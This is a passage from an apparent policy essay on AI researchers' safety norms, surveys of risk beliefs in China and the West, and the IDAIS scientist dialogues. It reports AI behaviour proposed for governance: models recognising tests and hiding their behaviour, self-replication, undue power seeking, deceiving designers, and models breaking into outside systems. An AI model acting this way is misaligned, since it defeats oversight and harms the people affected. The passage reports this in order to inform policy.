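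A conference's rules also reach only the people who can submit to it. In 2026 NeurIPS alarmed many researchers by linking to an overly broad list of US sanctions, and it apologised for the error in its *2026 Conference* (2026).

### Pledges and protests over weapons

The 2015 letter on autonomous weapons was addressed mainly to governments. In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, the American non-profit that had coordinated the letter, published a pledge in which the signatories themselves promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Thousands of researchers signed, as did many organisations, including Google's AI laboratory DeepMind.

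Nobody checks whether the signatories keep this promise, so the compliance rate is unknown. Most of them probably had no plans to build such weapons. A pledge like this can still give an employee something to cite when a manager proposes a military project, but the effect is modest and hard to measure.

Google employees got a more visible result in 2018. In March they learned that the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 3,000 signed a letter of protest in April, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Belfield counts the protest among the AI community's clearest successes.

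The victory had limits, since the Pentagon continued Project Maven with other contractors. Two months after backing down, Google faced another protest, this time about a secret plan for a censored search engine in China. Two employees complained that fighting one project at a time amounted to "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". A company can also adopt a norm under pressure from its staff and abandon it when the pressure fades. In February 2025, Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles.

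### A code for alignment research

Alignment research tries to ensure that AI systems reliably behave in ways people find acceptable. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of conduct for the field. The code covers how researchers support their claims about safety, but not which systems anyone should build.

Its eight duties would together change ordinary practice a good deal. Researchers would register their plans in advance, release code and data, report failures as well as successes, and keep a running list of what they don't know. For a major safety claim, they would have to let an independent team try to break the result. The duties grow with the stakes, so an early idea needs little more than clear labelling, while a claim that a company uses to justify releasing a model must meet all eight. If publishing something could help people do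 harm, a committee that includes an outsider could approve withholding it and would record the decision publicly. Random audits would catch people who only pretend to comply.

As of 2026 the code is an untested proposal. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none of the ten cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its main claim. With so small a sample, the true share of papers citing such a check could plausibly be as high as 28 percent. Navaie also scored eight other papers against the code and describes independent verification as close to absent there too, although the scores are better than that description suggests, with near partial credit in three of the four subfields.

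Navaie expects few laboratories to adopt the code voluntarily, because whoever goes first must do extra checks while competitors move ahead. Navaie suggests that conferences make compliance a condition of acceptance, that funders reserve 5 to 10 percent of their safety budgets for attempts to refute important claims, and that regulators build the duties into their rules. Similarly, the Asilomar norm became much harder to ignore once the NIH made it a condition of funding.

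### Why enforcement may be harder in AI

The NIH's threat worked because most of the people doing recombinant-DNA research in 1976 needed its grants. But much of the work on frontier AI takes place in companies that pay for it themselves, so no public funder can cut them off. They also don't need a conference to accept their papers.

Companies once submitted some of their most important work to conferences. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, then its most advanced language model, had the longest impact statement at NeurIPS in 2020, at more than 4,000 words. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published the technical report itself and withheld details of how it had built the model. That report scored zero for transparency in Navaie's audit. Peer reviewers can't enforce a norm on work they never see, and colleagues elsewhere may not hear about the work until the product is on sale.

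Researchers also have a personal incentive to break a safety norm. Belfield cites press reports from 2018 of AI specialists with little industry experience earning $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Companies pay such sums mainly for people who can make systems more capable, and a researcher who holds back on principle may lose the money and the chance to work with the largest computers. Berg thought this kind of economic self-interest would defeat another Asilomar.

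AI researchers would also struggle to write a list like the one from 1975. "No toxin genes" and "no more than ten litres" are easy to check. A rule against making models dangerously capable is much vaguer, because the same training run can improve a model's medical advice and its ability to design a weapon. A researcher accused of breaking such a rule can usually find respectable colleagues who disagree.

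### The bargaining power of scarce researchers

However, companies need their researchers. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said in 2019 that there "aren't enough researchers to go around" and that individual researchers therefore had a lot of power. He advised them to avoid companies whose aims they disagreed with.

Belfield develops this into an argument about bargaining, in which an employer gives way when refusing would hurt it more than agreeing. AI companies depend on skilled people whom they can't quickly replace and who can find well-paid work elsewhere. Companies that sell to the public also worry about bad publicity. If a military project needs the consent of the government, the company's managers and its staff, any of the three can block it. In one small British survey, 16 percent of people working in AI said they had left a company over a product they thought might harm society,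 compared with 5 percent of technology workers in general.

Refusal to work is the most promising means of enforcement inside companies, where reviewers and funders have little influence. It can also prevent harm, since staff know about a project long before outsiders do. But few technology workers belong to unions, and many have signed agreements that stop them from speaking publicly, even after they leave. In 2020, Belfield expected universities to train many more specialists, which would make each of them easier to replace unless demand grew just as fast. Since then, AI systems have become able to do much of a programmer's work, which could make staff even easier to replace.

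Researchers with bargaining power also have to agree on what to bargain for. The Google employees won because thousands of them objected to the same contract. Many AI researchers want to build more capable systems, and a company can replace a few dissenters with people who see nothing wrong in the work. The problem is greater across borders, because if staff at an American or Chinese laboratory refuse to build something and their counterparts in the other country don't, the refusal may only change who builds it first.

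## Do AI researchers in China and the West share the same beliefs about risk?

Researchers in two countries can't hold each other to a safety norm unless they broadly agree about what could go wrong. It is hard to tell whether Chinese and Western AI researchers do, because the largest surveys of the profession include little about researchers working in China. The evidence on Chinese views comes mainly from speeches, papers and official documents, so it depends on which ones were selected. Haas's four-part definition of an epistemic community helps organize this evidence, since researchers may agree on one part and not on another.

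### Values

Most AI researchers seem to want roughly what other people want from AI. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024. Two-thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be accountable for the systems' effects. Respondents were keen for governments to fund AI research in healthcare and education, but much less keen on military AI.

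Nearly everyone can agree that AI should do good and that a catastrophe would be bad. Agreement is less certain about what future to hope for. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, wrote in 2015 about a machine "superbrain" that might surpass the human brain. According to the essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Huang hoped that humanity would merge into the superbrain's "even more magnificent" evolution, though he admitted that the superbrain might turn out to be a devil. Many people who work on AI safety would probably regard that merger as the catastrophe they are trying to prevent.

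### Causal beliefs in the surveys

The causal belief that matters most for safety norms is that a very capable AI system could escape human control, or help someone kill huge numbers of people, unless developers test it properly and hold it back if it fails. Surveys mostly cover these dangers rather than whether testing and holding systems back would prevent them.

O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents what worried them most about AI, and sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6 percent, ahead of misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. Only 3.4 percent named existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, and 4 percent named the problem of keeping AI under control and in line with human values.

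An earlier survey got a much more alarming result. In October 2023, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10 percent chance.

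These results are compatible, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent may still worry more about the fraud and fake news that AI is producing this year. But the wording of the 2023 survey probably mattered too. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they could predict the future and hides how uncertain they are. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also raised the possibility of an alarmist bias. Grace and colleagues themselves found that wording had large effects. When they asked in which year machines would have an even chance of outperforming humans at every task, the typical answer was 17 years away. When they named a year and asked for the probability, the typical answers put that even chance 34 years away. AI has advanced so far since 2023 that the survey's figures are best treated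 as historical.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 answered. Their beliefs tended to cluster. Some saw future AI as a tool with no goals of its own that people could always switch off, and thought the risks were overstated. Others expected it to act like an agent and develop a drive to preserve itself.

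The bundles of beliefs overlapped. About 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Many also didn't know the arguments. About 63 percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The people least familiar with such ideas were also the least worried. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their concepts better. That may be right, but people who think a danger is imaginary also have little reason to read about it.

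Response rates were low in all three surveys. Grace and colleagues offered $50 and got 15 percent, while Field got 10 percent. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire, and only about 5 percent of those invited finished it.

### How many of these researchers were Chinese?

About 8 percent of O'Donovan's respondents who named a country, or roughly 300 people, worked in China. The questionnaire was in English, and the paper does not report the answers of respondents in China separately. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) cites a count in which 26 percent of the world's top AI researchers in 2022 came from China. That count may include people who have since moved abroad, but China still looks badly underrepresented in the survey.

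Grace and colleagues compared respondents by where they took their first degree. On the extinction questions, those who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10 percent, against 5 percent for those who had studied in North America or Europe. The Asian figure doesn't show what researchers in China believe, because Asia also includes India, Japan and South Korea, and a graduate of a Chinese university may well be working in California. The groups did not differ on a broader question about how advanced AI would turn out in the long run, where the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent for every region.

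The clearest survey data from inside China are on students. China Brief's *Survey* covered 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, the country's two most prestigious, in April 2024. About 80 percent agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 7.5 percent thought the harms could outweigh the benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers around the world a similar question, and 9 percent thought the risks outweighed the benefits. The students seem about as optimistic as the researchers, but undergraduates are not a substitute for the people who run laboratories.

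### Three Chinese scientists

Public statements in China need careful reading because scholars there rarely contradict the Communist Party's line and sometimes repeat a message that officials have given them. But they have a good deal of freedom when the leadership has not settled on a view. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* draws mostly on speeches and articles in Chinese, many of them for audiences in China, so the statements are unlikely to have been meant to impress foreigners. Some speakers may still have been trying to look far-sighted. The essay covers three scientists, chosen because they have been among the most vocal about safety.

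Huang, who wrote the superbrain article, has been writing about the dangers the longest. A 2021 paper by Huang and six colleagues traced the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas, to sources including models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and the "uncontrollability of consciousness". The last seems to mean that a system might become aware of its situation and evade control. Huang has since distinguished sudden dangers from slow ones. The first atomic bomb frightened people at once, whereas pollution from chemical fertilisers built up gradually and was hard to measure. He counts the flood of low-quality AI text among the slow dangers. In 2024 he predicted that within twenty years AI would do anything a human can, far faster, and asked what would be left for people to do.

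Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, another state-backed institute, and worries mainly that safety research is falling behind. His "AI-45° Law" holds that an AI system's safety and capability should advance at the same rate, following a 45-degree line when plotted against each other. Zhou's laboratory has also proposed a three-rung ladder of safety techniques. On the lowest rung, training gets a system to behave roughly as people want. On the next, engineers can intervene in how it works. On the highest, the system examines its own conduct and keeps correcting its understanding of human values. The ladder identifies areas of research but is not a detailed plan for making AGI safe.

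Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who helped to found the field in China in the 1970s, thinks that trouble starts long before AI becomes very intelligent. "We have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary," he told a conference in 2022. Zhang meant that today's neural networks are opaque and break easily, and his remedy is a "third generation" of AI that combines learning from data with explicit knowledge. At that time he dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons and was more concerned about fraud with faked video. He has also warned of catastrophe if machines develop what he calls "subjective consciousness". (Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems, so he has a commercial reason to stress the problem.)

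These three researchers do not share a single Chinese position. Zhang believes that a machine cannot become intelligent without some freedom, so complete control is impossible. Zhou expects the safest systems will be those that can reflect on their own values, which would seem to require the kind of freedom that worries Zhang. Zhang doubted in 2022 that anyone would make weapons with AI, while Zhou's laboratory has done much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities.

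The range in the West is at least as wide. Field cites Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who puts it at effectively zero. None of the three Chinese scientists dismisses the danger as LeCun does, but an essay about scientists who are vocal on safety was very unlikely to include one who did.

### Comparing statements and documents

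Wasil and Durgin collected public statements by experts and officials in China and the United States, giving priority to senior people. They searched Chinese sources for terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment" and followed a similar procedure for the United States. In both countries they found concern about AGI, AI systems that escape human control, and an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own improvement.

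Some Chinese researchers have warned bluntly about AI. Scientists in Peking University's computer science department wrote that the default result of an intelligence explosion would "inevitably be catastrophic". Zhang Ya-Qin, who directs an AI institute at Tsinghua, compared AI to nuclear technology and said it might have been best never to discover uranium and radium. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences asked why a superintelligence should be kind to humans if humans can't be kind to other forms of life.

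This is good evidence that some senior scientists in China hold the same sort of causal belief as worried scientists in the West, including about the mechanisms. It doesn't establish how many do, because Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks. They describe the Chinese scholars who fear for humanity's existence as an influential minority. Their American sample also contains few scientists. Most of the people it quotes on the dangers are members of Congress, and the only two AI researchers quoted are Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Yoshua Bengio, who works in Montreal.

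For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gathered 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in April 2024 from national governments, companies and a few other bodies. They left out joint international declarations because they wanted to know how each country discusses AI at home. They sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy discussed, and two team members graded how much the countries overlapped on each.

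| Overlap | Risks | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing experts and other interested groups together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; models nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing; watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

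China and the United States agree most about ordinary engineering faults and uncontroversial policies, such as bringing experts together. They agree less about liability, which determines who pays for harm, and their views on extreme risks overlap only in part. Chinese documents contain some concern about AI systems that copy themselves or evade oversight, but American documents discuss this far more. A Chinese standards committee included chemical and biological weapons in a safety standard in 2024, then removed them from a later draft. Wasil and Durgin found that the same committee's security requirements cover content that violates "core socialist values", which no American laboratory tests for.

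These results are indirect evidence of what researchers believe. A standard or a company white paper shows what an institution was willing to publish, and the people who wrote it may privately worry about other things. Many of the American passages come from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which is no longer in force. Siddiqui and colleagues also resolved grading disagreements through discussion and did not measure how often the graders agreed, so the line between "moderate" and "weak" is partly a matter of judgement.

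### Tests of validity

Machine-learning researchers in China and the West judge everyday work by the same tests. They run a system on a public set of problems, compare its score with others' and submit the result to a conference. A researcher in Shanghai and one in Toronto can find out in an afternoon whose image classifier is better.

Navaie argues that safety claims need a different kind of evidence because a researcher has to show that a system will not do something even when somebody pushes it to. A success rate of 99.9 percent is excellent in most of AI, but the remaining 0.1 percent of cases may include a disaster. A system might also pass a test because it has recognised the test and is hiding how it would otherwise behave. Safety researchers don't consistently meet this standard. In Navaie's pilot study of ten alignment papers, only four reported how the system performed in the worst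 case or under attack.

American and Chinese institutions have also tested for different things. Siddiqui and colleagues describe a benchmark, from a think tank linked to the Chinese government, that listed hazardous chemicals under "content security" alongside gambling and pornography. In 2024, American institutions tested how much easier a model made it to build a weapon than the internet already did. A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents could pass the Chinese test but still fail the American one if it helps a chemist who never mentions them. Siddiqui and colleagues saw the two approaches converging, and the Shanghai laboratory's work on dangerous abilities is consistent with that.

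Arguments about systems that don't exist yet are even harder to test. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* calls Huang's 2021 paper muddled and suggests that the three scientists' ideas may not have been through the hard debate that ideas get on LessWrong, a web forum popular with Western safety researchers. The criticisms of Huang's paper look fair. But many machine-learning professors in the West wouldn't accept debate on a web forum as a test of an idea, so the complaint also shows how little agreement there is about who should judge these arguments.

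Of Haas's four parts, AI researchers are furthest from sharing this one. The ozone scientists could measure chlorine in the stratosphere by balloon, but no measurement available today would require both Yampolskiy and LeCun to change their minds.

### A common policy aim

Researchers who agree about the danger don't necessarily agree about what to do. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity. About 35 percent chose a slower pace, 39 percent chose a faster one, and the rest chose the current pace. AI researchers do not have a common policy enterprise when they are so evenly divided over how fast AI should advance.

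Support for safety research was much higher, with 70 percent wanting society to prioritise it more. The three Chinese scientists also want more of it. Zhou uses his 45-degree line to argue that safety must catch up, and Zhang has called for thorough evaluations, legal limits on deliberate misuse and worldwide standards. Huang signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked laboratories to pause work on models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. He later argued for building stronger defences instead of slowing AI down. But his own academy has produced little safety research, so it is unclear how far he has put this policy into practice.

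Some scientists from China and the West have signed joint statements with specific demands, but most researchers have never had to decide whether to sign one.

### A close-knit field and its critics

The researchers most worried about extreme risks do share a policy aim, and much else. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, made an ethnographic study of the AI safety field and found an epistemic community in its own right. They trace it to several overlapping groups that came together around effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources), existential risk and AI safety. It develops and passes on its ideas in four ways:

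- online community-building, through careers advice and web forums
- forecasts of AI progress
- research papers
- prize competitions

Apart from the papers, little of this resembles how an academic discipline usually forms. A newcomer can get careers advice, find colleagues and enter a competition without joining a university department. Members now work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations. According to a summary of Ahmed's research by Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, this guarantees them a continuing say in the global debate about AI.

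Such a field is cohesive by Cross's standards and ought to be influential, but cohesion can shut out criticism. Ahmed's group argue that this community's moral convictions and claims to knowledge have fused, so outsiders need to understand its culture before they can assess its claims. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that these researchers, by building their own intellectual world, escaped academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. They may also speak for very few of their colleagues. A minister in Beijing or London who hears that "AI scientists" fear extinction is misled if only 3 percent of AI researchers name it as their main worry.

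Grace and colleagues argue that concern about AI risk is widely held. In their survey, more than half of respondents gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, and this varied little with seniority. Only about a tenth said they had thought a great deal about the social impact of machines smarter than humans, so most were not activists. Those who had thought more about the question gave higher estimates. Thinking about it may make people worried, or people who are already worried may think about it more.

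Safety researchers can fairly claim that many of their colleagues take the danger from AI seriously, but not that most put it first or would accept slower progress because of it. They don't need a majority to count as an epistemic community, just as the Keynesians didn't need one among economists, as long as they don't present their view as the whole profession's.

### One community, several, or a small core?

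Machine-learning researchers as a whole are not an epistemic community, either in the West alone or in the West and China together. They share a discipline and some broad values, but they disagree about what advanced AI is likely to do, how to find out and how fast to develop it. Within the West, the safety field meets Haas's definition of an epistemic community fairly well, though it is weakest on shared tests of validity. Researchers who study the harms that AI already does, such as bias, are another candidate, with different priorities.

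AI researchers are divided about risk, but a small group of senior scientists in China and the West shares several beliefs. They think AI could escape human control, describe similar ways this might happen, and want much more work on safety. They have only begun to develop common tests for danger. It is not known how many Chinese researchers share these beliefs, and the most useful new evidence would be a survey in Chinese that asked them the same questions as their Western colleagues. For now, the group is an epistemic community of the weak kind that Cross describes. Its membership does not follow national lines, since Huang is considerably closer to Bengio than LeCun is on whether advanced AI could be catastrophic.

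## What have the scientists' dialogues produced?

Some senior scientists in China and the West who worry about losing control of AI now meet regularly, and they issued a joint statement after each of their five meetings between October 2023 and April 2026. Many also helped write a research agenda in Singapore in 2025 and revise it in 2026. Besides helping the scientists get to know each other, these meetings have mostly produced documents, so judging them means looking closely at what the documents ask for and who accepted them.

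### Who runs the International Dialogues

Four computer scientists convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS): Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize. Yao's course at Tsinghua has trained the founders of many leading Chinese technology companies, according to a 2024 *New York Times* report reprinted in Portside's *Sunday Science*.

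The Safe AI Forum, a bridging organisation, runs the meetings. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) reports that it began in 2023 inside FAR.AI, an American AI safety non-profit. It had become independent by May 2025, though FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, joined its board.

The forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. This removes an obvious conflict of interest but does not show who funds the forum. Each meeting also has local partners, which have included the Ditchley Foundation in England, the Berggruen Institute in Venice and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The Shanghai laboratory is state-backed and develops AI models, so the dialogues are less detached from AI development than the funding rule might suggest.

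### From Ditchley Park to Shanghai

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) dates it to 18–20 October 2023. The organisers published the statement on 31 October, just before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. The similar names have caused some confusion. Gardels, who edits the magazine of a later co-host, places the scientists' meeting at Bletchley in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

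Nineteen people signed a statement at Ditchley, four of them from institutions in China. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the full text. The signatories wanted governments to register models above a certain level of capability and to require independent audits of frontier developers. They also wanted any system that crossed certain red lines to be shut down immediately, but they didn't say what those red lines should be. Their most measurable demand was that leading developers spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

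The second meeting, in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024, supplied the red lines. There are five in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

- **Replication or improvement:** a system should need a person's explicit approval and help before it copies or improves itself.
- **Power seeking:** no system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons:** no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
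- **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception:** no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

The deception line matters most for enforcement, because inspectors can't rely on tests for the other four if a system can fool the inspectors. The signatories put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that their systems would not cross a line. Each country would write its own rules to a common standard, and its developers could sell abroad only if those rules passed an international audit.

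These red lines are still much vaguer than the list from Asilomar. People can disagree about what "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" mean, and the red line on cyberattacks sets no monetary threshold.

On the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The organisers report that the officials were enthusiastic. Expressing enthusiasm doesn't commit officials to anything, but the meeting does show that the scientists could reach them.

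At the Venice meeting of 5–8 September 2024, the scientists turned to how states could prevent anyone from crossing the lines. The resulting *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (IDAIS, 2024) makes three proposals.

Under the first proposal, countries would set up national AI safety authorities, and an international body would bring them together. The authorities would agree on how to register models and report incidents, and on tripwires and contingency plans for a disaster.

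The second is a "safety assurance framework", which sorts models by how dangerous they might be. Experts would set early-warning thresholds, levels of ability that suggest a model is at or near a red line. A model below the thresholds would need only limited testing. Before releasing a model above them, its developer would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. Governments could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further. Monitoring would continue after release, since a model may behave differently once it interacts with millions of users and other AI systems.

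The third is a set of international funds for research on AI safety and verification. At first, the research would help a government check its own developers' claims. Later it might let one government check another's claims, for example about a large training run, using audits, software records or features built into AI chips. The signatories were thinking of arms control, and pointed out that trusted verification methods had made agreements possible before despite political tension.

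The fourth meeting, in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025, dealt mainly with AI systems that deceive people. The signatories wanted developers to test models rigorously before release and monitor them afterwards. They also called for global, verifiable red lines and for research into systems that are safe by design.

Concordia AI's *Special Edition* observes that much of this repeated earlier statements, but that the scientists now described the danger as present rather than future. They wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their makers' safety efforts. Concordia AI is itself a bridging organisation based in Beijing, and its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the statement.

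### London, April 2026

Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted the fifth meeting at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. All four original conveners signed its statement, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the full text in both languages.

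This time the scientists wrote mainly about people who use AI to attack others. They predicted that within a year, groups or individuals with very few resources would gain some of the hacking abilities that only states used to have. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. They wrote that in two years the best systems had gone from performing well below doctoral-level experts to outperforming them at designing laboratory procedures and working out why an experiment had failed.

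The change of subject makes political sense because, as with missile defence, each side has a selfish reason to act. A rule against AI systems that seek power might make one country lose its lead over the other, but neither the United States nor China wants a criminal gang to be able to shut down hospitals. The signatories said that the two countries had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

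The London dialogue also produced the most detailed demands of the series, with six priorities for cyberattacks and six for biology. Under the cyberattack priorities, governments and developers would agree on levels of hacking ability that trigger testing and, where necessary, a delayed release. They would set this out in a legal compact instead of relying on voluntary promises. Developers would let trusted defenders use a powerful model first, to repair weaknesses before attackers found them, and would check the identity of later users. Under the biology priorities, governments would require screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, would filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data.

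Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models, so the demands on such models would fall heavily on China. Scientists' support for a rule is better evidence of what they believe when the rule would burden their own country than when it is aimed at a rival.

### Did the demands become more specific?

The dialogues have produced statements that grew more specific, though unevenly. The Ditchley statement asked for red lines, the Beijing statement named five, and the Venice statement described how a regulator would decide which models needed a closer look. By London, the signatories were specifying who should do what, which is what separates a norm from a principle in Finnemore's account. But none of the full statements gives a numerical threshold for a dangerous ability. The London signatories asked governments and developers to set the thresholds and didn't suggest any.

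The statements' demand for money became less specific over time. The Ditchley and Beijing statements both asked for a third of research spending. The Venice statement was published in two versions. In the copy that Gardels printed, the new funds should eventually reach "a third of AI research and development", while in an unofficial archive copy they should reach "a significant fraction" of it. The two copies also define a safety case differently. One asks for a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community, and the other for a transparent demonstration that the probability of harm is low. Presumably someone revised the text after the meeting, perhaps because a signatory objected to the figure. The London statement had no spending target.

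The aims also became more modest. The Beijing red line on cyberattacks concerned what a system can do, so a system could cross it without attacking anyone. Two years later, the London signatories wrote that some frontier systems could already carry out offensive operations that used to take specialists weeks. If that is right, developers have crossed the Beijing line or come very close to it. The London signatories asked developers to delay the release of such systems and control who uses them, and didn't mention red lines. In doing so, they accepted that the systems will exist.

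London's prediction about hacking is also useful because it has a deadline of roughly April 2027, so researchers in any country can check whether it comes true. Few claims about AI risk give those who disagree such a clear test.

### What a signature shows

A signature shows at least that a named person endorsed a text, but it can be hard to confirm who signed. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 31 signatories for Venice, while *International Dialogues on AI Safety* marks 33 people as having signed. The two extra names are Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist, and Zhang Ya-Qin, one of the four conveners. A photograph confirms that Zhang was at the Venice meeting.

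People who signed a dialogue's statement may not have been at the meeting in person. The organisers name Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of today's AI, among the participants in the Beijing meeting of March 2024. Yet Concordia AI wrote that his trip to Shanghai in July 2025 appeared to be his first visit to China. Both can be true if he joined the Beijing meeting by video, as he did in Venice. Taking part also doesn't prove that someone agreed with the statement. The organisers describe Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as a prominent participant in the Shanghai dialogue, but he isn't listed as a signatory, although two of his laboratory's researchers are. He may have had an institutional reason for not signing, but there is no public explanation.

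The lists are more useful for showing who belongs to the network. Chinese institutions account for four of the 19 signatories at Ditchley, 13 of the 24 in Beijing and 15 of the 32 in Shanghai, a substantial share of the signatories. Seven people signed all of the first four statements, if Zhang signed in Venice. Two of the seven, Gleave and the Safe AI Forum's director, Fynn Heide, helped to organise the meetings. Nine of the Ditchley signatories also signed in Shanghai. This core is reasonably stable but very small. By comparison, the Pugwash conferences drew some 430 scientists within ten years.

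The signatories also change with the host. Three leaders of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, including Huang Tiejun, signed in Beijing, but nobody from the academy signed in Shanghai.

Some signatories work for companies that build advanced AI. Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, signed the Beijing red lines. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. Their signatures are more surprising than a professor's because the rules would bind their employers, but signing didn't commit the companies to anything. Two Shanghai signatories came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated body that evaluates AI systems and helps write standards. Their signatures suggest that the authorities were at least comfortable with the text.

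An open letter is weaker evidence of agreement across borders than the dialogues' statements, because signing one takes little effort. In October 2026, after several companies' models had broken into outside systems, 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). They asked developers to keep models with hacking abilities disconnected from the internet at first, and proposed an international body to record containment failures. Among the signatories whose surnames begin with A to F, only one works in China, Duan Haixin of Tsinghua. The letter is good evidence of what many Western computer scientists think. The dialogues' statements have far fewer signatories, but most of them had spent days discussing the problem with people from the other country.

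### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government convened a larger and more official meeting on 26 April 2025, where participants wanted to agree on which technical research would do most to make AI safe. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI)* reports more than a hundred participants from universities, companies and governments, and *Strengthening global AI Safety* puts the number of countries at 11. Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls the result a "living document", and the organisers revised it after a second meeting on 18–19 May 2026, which drew more than a hundred people from 13 countries.

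*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes how the participants settled on its text. The writers started from the 2025 edition and drew on other reviews of the field. They sent a draft to a steering committee of 14 and to everyone attending the conference, then revised it several times in response to written comments and discussion. This procedure tends to keep whatever nobody strongly objects to. The contributors took part as individuals and are listed because they helped, which is a weaker commitment than signing a statement.

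The 2025 edition sorted research into three areas. Risk assessment means measuring how dangerous a system is, development means building systems that do what people intend, and control means monitoring systems in use and stepping in when they go wrong. The 2026 edition added a fourth area, societal resilience, because growing misuse had shown that prevention wasn't enough. This area includes research on repairing software faster than attackers can exploit it.

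The priorities within these areas also changed. The new edition puts more weight on open-weight models, which it estimates are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. It also gives more attention to models that can tell when someone is testing them, and to the growing use of AI systems to supervise other AI systems. A companion report on AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little human help, sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure a person can interrupt it. Casper and Mindermann concede that some of these are much harder to put into practice than others, especially where many agents work together.

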